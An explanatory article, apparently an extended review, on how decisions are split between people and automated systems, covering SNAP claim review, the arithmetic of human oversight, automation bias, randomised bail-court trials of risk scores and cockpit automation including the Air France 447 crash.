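# Humans and machines in operational, decision-making and policy roles: the efficiency and safety case, and the risk of over-reliance

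## How decisions are divided between people and machines, and why

Function allocation is the engineers' term for deciding which parts of a job people do and which parts machines do. Research on it began in 1951 with a report on air traffic control. The same question now comes up wherever software can make a judgement that used to need a trained person, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a car should brake, or whether a family qualifies for help with food. Organisations that bring in such software usually give it some or most of the work and keep a person to decide, approve or watch. How well that works depends on exactly what the machine does and how good the person is at noticing when it is wrong.

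### One benefit claim, four ways

Low-income households in the United States can apply to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) for help buying food. Traditionally, a caseworker reads the household's pay stubs and rent receipts, enters the figures, calculates the award and authorises it. Caseworkers sometimes mistype a wage or leave out a housing cost that the household reported.

The agency can keep the caseworker in charge and add a decision-support system, software that recommends or ranks options but leaves the formal decision to a person. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated two such systems for an experienced colleague who double-checks claims before payment. One is a statistical model that estimates each claim's chance of containing an error, without showing where the error is. The other is a large language model that reads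 the file and identifies a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match the pay stub.

The software can also work out the award itself, but an officer has to approve it before it takes effect. This is called having a human in the loop. Finally, the software can calculate and pay the award without anyone's approval. If a supervisor watches the payments and can stop them, there is a human on the loop; otherwise the software runs unsupervised. Software that also writes to the employer for a missing pay stub, books an interview and updates the record is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and takes actions rather than only giving answers.

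These arrangements differ sharply on paper in who decides, but the differences are less clear in practice. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced an algorithm that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the custody decisions, but they frequently followed the score, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator of the EU's own institutions. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the process is equivalent to an automated one. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that someone who understands nothing about an output can still satisfy a formal approval rule that requires only a yes or a no, though he grants that a one-word approval can also follow real deliberation.

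Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. A caseworker makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong income figure from the software, and an error of omission by overlooking a problem because the software did not flag it. Omissions can be built into the design. A language model cannot flag income from a job that the applicant never disclosed, and in one of Chohlas-Wood's schemes reviewers check the flags on a claim and search no further. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. According to *AI, Meet Human* (2024), each mistake that overseers perceive makes them more inclined to reject the next output.

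### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a decision into four stages instead of treating it as a single act: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the lowest level, the machine offers no help, and at the highest, it acts without involving a person. In between are machines that wait for approval and machines that act unless someone vetoes them in time.

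For the food-benefit claim, gathering means fetching the pay records, analysis means checking whether they agree with the application, choice means setting the award, and action means sending the money. An agency could have computers send every payment and still have a caseworker set every award, so neither "automated" nor "not automated" would describe it well.

The stages also overlap. A risk score is part of the analysis, and the caseworker still makes the decision. But when an agency has only enough staff to review the top tenth of the ranking, the score determines which claims nobody will look at again, which is a decision about households even if no official would describe it as one.

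The model is useful for describing who does what, but weaker at predicting how people will behave. Replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the gap between the models' predictions and real-life observations is frustrating.

The Fitts list, an older rule for dividing the work, comes from the 1951 report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the list, people are better than machines at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from particulars and exercising judgement, while machines are better at speed, force, routine, computation and doing many things at once. The report compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. In *Why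 the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list as a rough account of why automation happens at all. They argue that organisations automate where the machine performs better on precision, power, speed or cost. Critics of the list reply that a machine which takes over a task also changes the work that remains.

### Three claims in one argument

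People who argue for giving a role to a machine on grounds of efficiency and safety usually claim that the machine is faster or cheaper, makes better decisions, and harms fewer people. These are separate claims that need different evidence.

Efficiency depends on the full cost of a finished decision in time and money, including the hours people spend checking the output and repairing mistakes. The software's speed accounts for little of that cost. American states have a strong reason to care about the cost of checking SNAP claims, because from October 2027 a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs, which the federal government used to cover in full. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, review guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined the scores with AI flags.

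The factor of seven comes mostly from the assumed hit rates. A flag takes five minutes to check, 80% of flags point to real errors, and reviewers correct 80% of those errors, so one correction takes about eight minutes of staff time. Without a flag, the reviewer spends ten minutes on a whole category of the file, such as earned income, and finds and corrects any errors in it half the time. If one such category in five contains an error, one correction takes 100 minutes. The cost advantage held under a wide range of other assumptions. However, the study did not test a language model on case files. It simulated flags by taking errors that auditors had recorded, dropping some at random and adding false flags. Chohlas-Wood calls the effectiveness of generative AI at finding SNAP errors largely unproven.

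That is a gap in the effectiveness claim, the claim that decisions come out right more often. Testing it requires a standard of correctness that depends neither on the machine nor on the staff it would replace. SNAP has something close. Every month, state administrators draw a random sample of households that receive benefits, and state auditors review those files again, re-interview people and collect new information. A fair test would give the same cases to caseworkers, to the software, and to caseworkers using the software. People skip the last comparison because they assume that a person and a machine together must do better than either alone, which the EDPS lists among the flawed assumptions about oversight.

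Testing the safety claim means counting harms, recording how severe they are and who suffers them, and comparing them with the harms people would have caused in the same conditions. This is hard when harms are rare. If software does serious damage once in 10,000 decisions, a trial of 1,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of showing none.

Any of the claims can be true while another is false. Suppose caseworkers get 60 cases in 1,000 wrong, overpaying in 50 and refusing a family that qualifies in 10. Software gets 40 wrong, overpaying in 10 and refusing a family that qualifies in 30. The software is more accurate and probably cheaper, but three times as many families wrongly go without help. These numbers are invented, but the problem is plausible, because the official SNAP error rate covers only households that receive benefits and so omits families the agency wrongly refused. Efficiency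 can also suffer when people redo the machine's work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their load.

### What automation leaves for people to do

That experiment is a small part of a larger argument that is the source of much of the later worry about human oversight. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave him an arbitrary collection of the rest, essentially monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

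An operator who takes over from a machine needs skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the process swing back and forth. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator works more like a beginner. This decline in a person's ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over is called skill loss. It is especially harmful because operators usually have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is harder than normal. They also lack knowledge of the current situation. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over in a hurry has no time to do this.

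Bainbridge thought human monitoring was close to hopeless. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

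Even an operator who pays full attention is being asked to check a machine that the organisation installed because it does the job better than the operator. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear on what grounds the operator can overrule the machine. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds the same irony in some medical AI, but it also reports studies in which operators did spot a system's errors, and calls the research on oversight mixed overall.

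The frantic takeover mostly disappears in a benefits office, because a claim file does not drift out of control while the reviewer reads it. Skill loss and the impossible task remain. A caseworker who has approved computed awards for three years without calculating any is poorly placed to spot a wrong one. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Her remedies were mostly forms of practice, such as a short period of hands-on control in every shift or time on a simulator. Such practice costs money, and operators of the systems that fail least often may need the most of it, because they get the least practice in their daily work.

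### The arithmetic of review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out three increasingly demanding standards for oversight. Under handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Under error detection, the person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires more than finding errors, because the person must correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, well enough that the pair outperforms either the person or the system alone.

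Let e be the machine's error rate. Let c be the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that its reviewer notices and corrects. And let w be the wrong-override rate, the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Of all decisions, a share e(1 − c) are machine errors that slip through, and a share (1 − e)w are correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is the sum:

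e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

This is lower than e only if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·w, meaning that the reviewer corrects more errors than he or she introduces.

If a machine decides 1,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong, it makes 50 errors and 950 correct decisions. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors corrects 20 and misses 30. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 3% of the correct decisions, that adds 28.5 errors on average. The total is 58.5, and the error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%. A better reviewer, who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct decisions, leaves 20 errors and adds 9.5, which lowers the rate to 2.95%.

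Correct outputs normally far outnumber errors, so small differences in w matter a great deal, and they matter more as the machine improves. With the catch rate held at 40%, the limits are these:

| Machine's error rate | Wrong-override rate below which review helps |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.40% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% |

At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who spoils one correct claim in 200 already does more harm than good. If reviewers lose skill and catch fewer errors while engineers lower the error rate, both changes reduce the share of correct claims a reviewer can spoil before review does net harm.

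Telling reviewers to be more suspicious will probably raise the catch rate, but it is likely to raise the wrong-override rate too. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, in which a person's ability to tell errors from correct outputs is separate from their readiness to raise an alarm. Urging suspicion mostly changes that readiness, and reviewers need something more to get better at spotting errors, such as better evidence in the file, more time or more training.

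Reviewers may also notice a machine's error without correcting it. *EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment in which experts rated teaching videos and judged an AI system's ratings, some of which had planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If they had overridden the AI whenever they disagreed, review would have helped only if the AI was wrong more than about 18% of the time. But they rarely acted on their doubts. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the instances with a planted error and 17% of those without. They noticed 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest, so a single figure for how often a reviewer catches errors is a simplification.

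An agency can choose which claims its reviewers check. The reviewer described earlier, who catches 40% of errors and spoils 3% of correct claims, makes things worse by checking everything. Suppose instead that the 100 claims with the highest risk scores contain half of the 50 errors, and the reviewer checks only those claims. He or she repairs 10 errors and spoils about 2 of the 75 correct claims, so the overall error rate falls to about 4.2%. This assumes that the reviewer performs as well on risky claims as on ordinary ones, which may be optimistic, since claims that are hard for the software may well be hard for people too.

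All of this counts every error as equally serious, which is rarely true. If the machine typically errs by refusing a family that qualifies, and the reviewer by overpaying slightly, an agency might reasonably keep the reviewer even though this raises the error rate to 5.85%. The reviewer corrects 20 decisions for every 28.5 made wrong, so keeping the reviewer is worthwhile if the corrected errors are more than about 1.4 times as serious as the new ones.

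Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) treats it as worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of error by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. The better reviewer in the example cuts the error rate by 2.05 percentage points, so spending five minutes on each claim is worthwhile if an average error wastes more than about four hours of staff time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) made a similar calculation for an AI model that checked AI drafts against company financial statements. Each lookup of a line was counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check of nine lines, which took 27 minutes, was worthwhile once more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. Nine lookups caught every planted error and a single lookup caught a third of them, so partial checks can also be worthwhile.

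Whether a reviewer should lean towards accepting or overruling the machine therefore depends partly on whose errors matter. The EU's AI Act warns overseers about automation bias but does not mention the opposite fault, overruling a machine that is right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) suggests reading this as a choice to tolerate human error as long as power over decisions does not shift to the machine, and warns that companies may respond by designing systems that encourage people to overcorrect. Overcorrection may do little damage when the machine is wrong one time in five. But when it is wrong once in a thousand, even a reviewer who catches every error will increase the total number of errors by wrongly overruling just over one in a thousand correct decisions.

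## Trials of people deciding with machine advice

Experiments can show whether people reviewing machine advice correct more errors than they introduce. Most use volunteers in a laboratory or online. A few use officials doing their ordinary jobs, and some of the most detailed of these come from bail courts in the United States.

### What the laboratory experiments add up to

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. Those papers described 106 experiments, many of which tested several versions of a system, giving 370 comparisons.

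The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues put them on one scale using Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of results around their average), with a slight correction for small samples. If results follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 puts the average result for people and AI together at about the 41st percentile of the comparison group, and a g of 0.64 puts it at about the 74th.

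The two main results differ because they use different comparison groups. People with AI help did clearly better than people without it, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

| People and AI together, compared with | g | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
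| The better of the two, creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In one of the pooled experiments, people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. Alone, they were right 55% of the time. Seeing an AI's predictions raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points, to 69%, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so a website that wanted the fewest mistakes should have used the AI without the people. For every 100 reviews, people wrongly overruled the AI four more times than they correctly overruled it. The totals do not show how often they did each.

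The same researchers used the same set-up for identifying birds, again with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone scored 81%, and people with the AI scored 90%. That left 10 errors in 100, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, a catch rate of 63% or more.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at telling when to trust it. This hypothesis fits the last two rows of the table. The largest losses came when people checked a machine that outperformed them, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

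The difference between deciding and creating is statistically significant but less certain. About 85% of the comparisons involved decisions and only about 10% involved creation, so the estimate for creation is imprecise and its interval includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work divides more naturally, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine details to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

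These findings do not show that adding a person always does harm. Results varied widely between experiments, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explained only some of the variation. Many participants were students or online workers with no experience of the task. The pooled experiments also leave out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone. To choose between a person and an AI working alone, an organisation needs to run its own trial to find out which performs better.

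### Newer experiments, including those with language models

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were older kinds of AI that classify or predict, so language models might have been expected to produce different results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis's studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss against the better of the person or the machine working alone, a hint that results were already improving.

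*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same team, does not support this. People with AI still did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but the combination still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). That interval overlaps the earlier one, so the update does not show that combinations are getting worse, but it also gives no sign that better AI has fixed the problem.

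The update has 1,955 comparisons with people working alone, but only 171 of them also measured the AI alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, cannot show whether the person improved on the AI's own performance. Researchers are mostly testing whether the tool helps its user, which is an easier standard to meet than outperforming the AI alone.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Shortly after an arrest, an American court decides on what terms the person can go free until the case is over. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges mainly choose between a signature bond, a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must deposit to be released. They weigh the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

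The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula that scores those risks from the person's age and criminal history. It gives two scores from 1 to 6 and a warning flag for violent crime, and a second formula turns them into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the split was effectively random because a clerk assigned the case numbers in sequence and prosecutors could not predict them. The paper describes the study as the first real-world randomised trial of such scores.

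Judging whether the scores improved decisions is difficult. Researchers can see whether someone released on a signature bond offends, but if the judge demands cash instead, they cannot see what that person would have done on a signature bond. They therefore cannot tell whether the demand for cash was necessary. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose that in each half of the trial, 75 of every 100 people would behave well if released on a signature bond. If judges without scores release 60 of those 75 this way and judges with scores release 57, unnecessary demands for cash rise from 15 to 18. The researchers can calculate this increase of three from the 60 and the 57, which they observe, without knowing the 75.

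*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to interim data from 1,891 cases. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they did not see it and in about 25% when they did, so the advice had some influence. But the rate of wrong decisions did not change measurably, and judges demanded cash in about a quarter of cases either way.

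Using the formula alone would have meant requiring cash bail in about 36% of cases. Because the formula never decided cases on its own, Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done, but the range was narrow enough to show that it would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did. For violent crime, judges working alone did better than the formula even if an unnecessary cash requirement counted only about a third as much as a wrongful release. The researchers also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed, and its decisions were also harsher than the judges'. Judges could consider the police officer's sworn account of the arrest and what the lawyers said about the person's job and family, which neither the formula nor Llama 3 had.

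In the final results, published as *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that the recommendations had changed decisions modestly. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the court had the scores, compared with 58% when it did not. But new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities all stayed about the same. About 28% of people in cases with scores went on to commit a new crime, compared with 27% in cases without.

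Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If the second explanation is right, the trial could not have shown much improvement in crime or attendance, however good the advice was. An organisation testing whether advice helps should first check that the decision affects the outcome it measures.

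The county planned to print the scores in all eligible cases from 3 January 2020, four years before the final results, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

### Judges who overrule the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where every judge sees each defendant's risk score. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's formula recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants and release for everyone else. Judges overruled 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

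A judge may override the formula because they think it has misjudged the defendant, or because they are more lenient than the people who set its cut-off. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the city had instead released the 83% with the lowest scores. In this comparison, a lenient judge who agrees with the formula's ranking performs the same as the formula.

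Some defendants whom the formula would have released were jailed, so the records again do not show how they would have behaved if released. The researchers relied on the rota, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random within a shift. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases show how that whole group behaves. For the remaining defendants, the researchers estimated behaviour by extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

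On average, the judges did worse than the formula. The share of people they released who missed court or were rearrested was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the formula at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the formula, while about 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overruled the formula about as often as the others, and for similar defendants. Supervisors can easily count overrides, but in this city the count would not have identified the better judges. Their better results seem to come from how they used information that the formula lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges were also more likely to have worked in law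 enforcement.

The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became less willing to release other defendants. The chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, shows a fall of up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such fall.

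Angelova and colleagues can estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they can identify them. Even with years of records, the estimates for individual judges are too noisy for the city to pick out the best 10%, let them overrule the formula, and require the other judges to follow it.

### Why the two courts give different answers

The judges looked better than the formula in Wisconsin, but the formula looked better than nine in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers set up the comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county used them, so a harsh cut-off counted against the formula. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the cut-off by matching release rates, so they compared only how well the judges and the formula ranked defendants. A formula that ranks defendants well but has a harsh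 cut-off could therefore do worse than judges in the first comparison and better in the second.

The formulas probably also differed in quality. Griffin and colleagues found that the Wisconsin scores were only weakly related to what people did after release. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its formula on its own defendants and updated it several times. Angelova and colleagues report that this formula predicted misconduct nearly as well as a much more sophisticated algorithm.

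The judges also worked under different conditions. In the mid-Atlantic city, they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. They had less chance than the Wisconsin judges to learn useful information that was missing from the formula.

The mid-Atlantic result assumes that a trend extends to defendants whom judges kept in jail, and that judges care only about misconduct. The law there requires this of judges, and the results held when the researchers separately analysed different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, but the method would understate the skill of a judge with other aims. The Wisconsin comparison between judges with and without scores needs fewer assumptions, although Ben-Michael and colleagues present their interim figures mainly as an illustration of their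 method. The direct test would be to let a formula decide cases by itself, which neither court did.

The mid-Atlantic result matches the laboratory finding that people lower the performance of a machine that is better than they are. The Wisconsin result fits less well. In the laboratory, people who were better than the AI usually gained from its help, but these judges gained nothing measurable, perhaps because they learned so little from the scores. Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research on courts in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

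### What makes people follow the machine too readily

Judges in both places often overruled their formulas, so they did not follow them automatically. But people may also follow advice because it protects them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. She suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame.

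If people over-rely on machine advice because they fear blame, more scrutiny may make the problem worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. This put more people in jail but hardly changed misconduct.

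The effort of disagreeing is another possible cause. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure supposedly produced by an AI, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures and planted errors of the kinds that language models make. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

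People who had to supply the correction rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was if anything slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, although this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work therefore made people more accepting, as the automation bias account predicts, but not less accurate. If an agency let reviewers flag errors without fixing them, the reviewers would probably catch more errors, but somebody else would have to fix them and deal with more false alarms.

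The experiment also had an unusually bad machine. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, so a participant who accepted everything would have scored 43%. This affects the finding that people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than people who liked it. The sceptics missed fewer errors but wrongly rejected more correct figures. With four wrong figures to every three correct ones, this raised their overall accuracy, because catching an extra percentage point of the errors makes up for wrongly rejecting an extra 1.3 points of the correct figures. When a machine is rarely wrong, wrong rejections matter far more, so an organisation with an accurate machine could easily end up with more errors if it recruited sceptics because of this study.

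Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% did not help. It may have been too small to matter, but Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying and the task was hard. If that is right, training in the rules would do more than incentives, though the organisation would have to pay for it.

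Motivation may still matter when the decision is part of someone's job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, and the other studies that used such experts found much weaker evidence of bias. Many of the studies that found bias used online workers who had no stake in the answer and an incentive to hurry. Experiments on such workers may therefore exaggerate how readily professionals accept bad advice. Using experts, however, makes an experiment slower and more expensive.

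People have good reason to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Earlier experiments reviewed by Beck and colleagues found more automation bias when a system had performed well, and more errors when people saw its strengths before its weaknesses. In their own experiment, however, participants who began with three correct figures behaved much like those who began with three wrong ones. But seeing three correct figures is a poor substitute for working for years with software that is almost never wrong. An organisation might counter over-reliance by planting known errors among the real cases, which would also let it measure what share of them reviewers catch. Reviewers would then spend part of their day on made-up cases, and somebody would have to make sure that no planted error affected a real person.

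Giving people more time is the simplest remedy, but it slows the work. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who spent longer on the task tended to be more accurate and to miss fewer errors, controlling for other characteristics, but they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign the time at random, so slower participants may just have been more careful people.

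Explanations, which designers often hope will help people see when the machine is wrong, made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Showing how confident the AI was made no significant difference either. In one study that Beck and colleagues review, misleading explanations reduced performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. Explanations also take time to read, so an organisation should ask for evidence that a particular kind works before paying for it.

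Another approach is to make people decide before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021, along with other designs that push people to think for themselves, such as making them wait for the AI's answer. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Staff may well try to avoid a procedure they dislike.

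Deciding before seeing the machine's advice also uses up the time the machine was supposed to save. By Chohlas-Wood's timings for food-benefit claims, a reviewer who had to search a category of the file before seeing the AI's flag would spend fifteen minutes, three times as long as with the flag alone. That may be reasonable for a few high-stakes decisions or a random sample of routine ones, but requiring it for every claim would defeat the system's purpose.

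All of these remedies assume that the person and the machine both make the whole decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the work in advance, with the machine doing only the parts it is clearly better at. They found only three experiments that had tried this. On average, these showed a small gain over the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain.

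## Airliner and fighter cockpits

Passenger jets have had some form of automatic flight control since the 1950s, and investigators publish long reports on serious crashes. Aviation therefore offers better evidence than most fields on what automation prevents and how it fails.

### Accident rates by generation of airliner

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations by their cockpit technology. The last available ten-year average for each generation is:

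| Generation, and first year | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Period ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, 1952 | Dials, early autopilots | 2.45 | Early 1980s |
| Second, 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttle | 1.11 | Late 2000s |
| Third, 1980 | Electronic displays, flight computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| Fourth, 1988 | Electronic controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 2025 |

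The last rate is about 98% lower than the first, but automation is not the only cause. The periods are decades apart, and during that time regulation improved and airlines began training crews to work as a team. Airbus attributes a notable part of the fall to regulation, training and safety culture. Some of the new equipment, such as a display that shows where the aircraft is, also leaves the decision with the pilot.

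Even when both are measured over the same ten years, fourth-generation airliners have less than a third of the fatal accident rate of third-generation ones, though they may also fly for richer airlines or to better airports. Airbus classes the Boeing 737 MAX as third-generation, so the older generation's rate includes two crashes that software helped to cause.

The kinds of accident that became rarer are better evidence of the technology's effect. Crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87% less frequent in the third generation, which introduced terrain warnings, than in the second. Fatal losses of control were 91% less frequent in the fourth generation than in the third, and Airbus' *Accident Rates* credits the computers that stop a pilot from pitching or banking too far. Runway overruns and veer-offs fell by 60%. Better training alone would probably not have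 reduced the accidents each technology addressed by so much. But the averages cover the whole period since 1958, so differences between eras still affect them.

Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It put that year's rate for all jets at 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), which works out at 0.21 per million. Both rates are very low. They differ partly because Airbus left out the Air India crash in Ahmedabad, since investigators had not yet established the cause.

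### Air France 447: the autopilot hands back control

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings no longer matched. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust.

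The computers also withdrew the protection that normally prevents a stall, because it needs reliable speed data. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The co-pilot therefore had to fly by hand just as the aircraft lost its main defence against this mistake. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, gives the sequence:

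| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speed readings |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display recovers |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. When the stall warning sounded, he applied full thrust but kept pulling the nose up. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. When the captain came back, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

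The BEA could only infer what the pilots were thinking. The pilot at the controls may have mistaken the stalled aircraft's shaking for a sign of excessive speed. He may also have shared a common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall. Guidance bars on his display had vanished and then reappeared, indicating that he should raise the nose. The correct procedure was to switch the bars off. If he followed them instead, he made an error of commission.

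The stall warning stopped when the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the reading of the wings' angle to the airflow. Lowering the nose restored both the reading and the warning, so the right action seemed to set off the alarm. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling up again.

The screen showed no message that the speed readings disagreed. The crew had to work this out from the consequences while other messages came and went. Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator, but neither had done so at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is much smaller.

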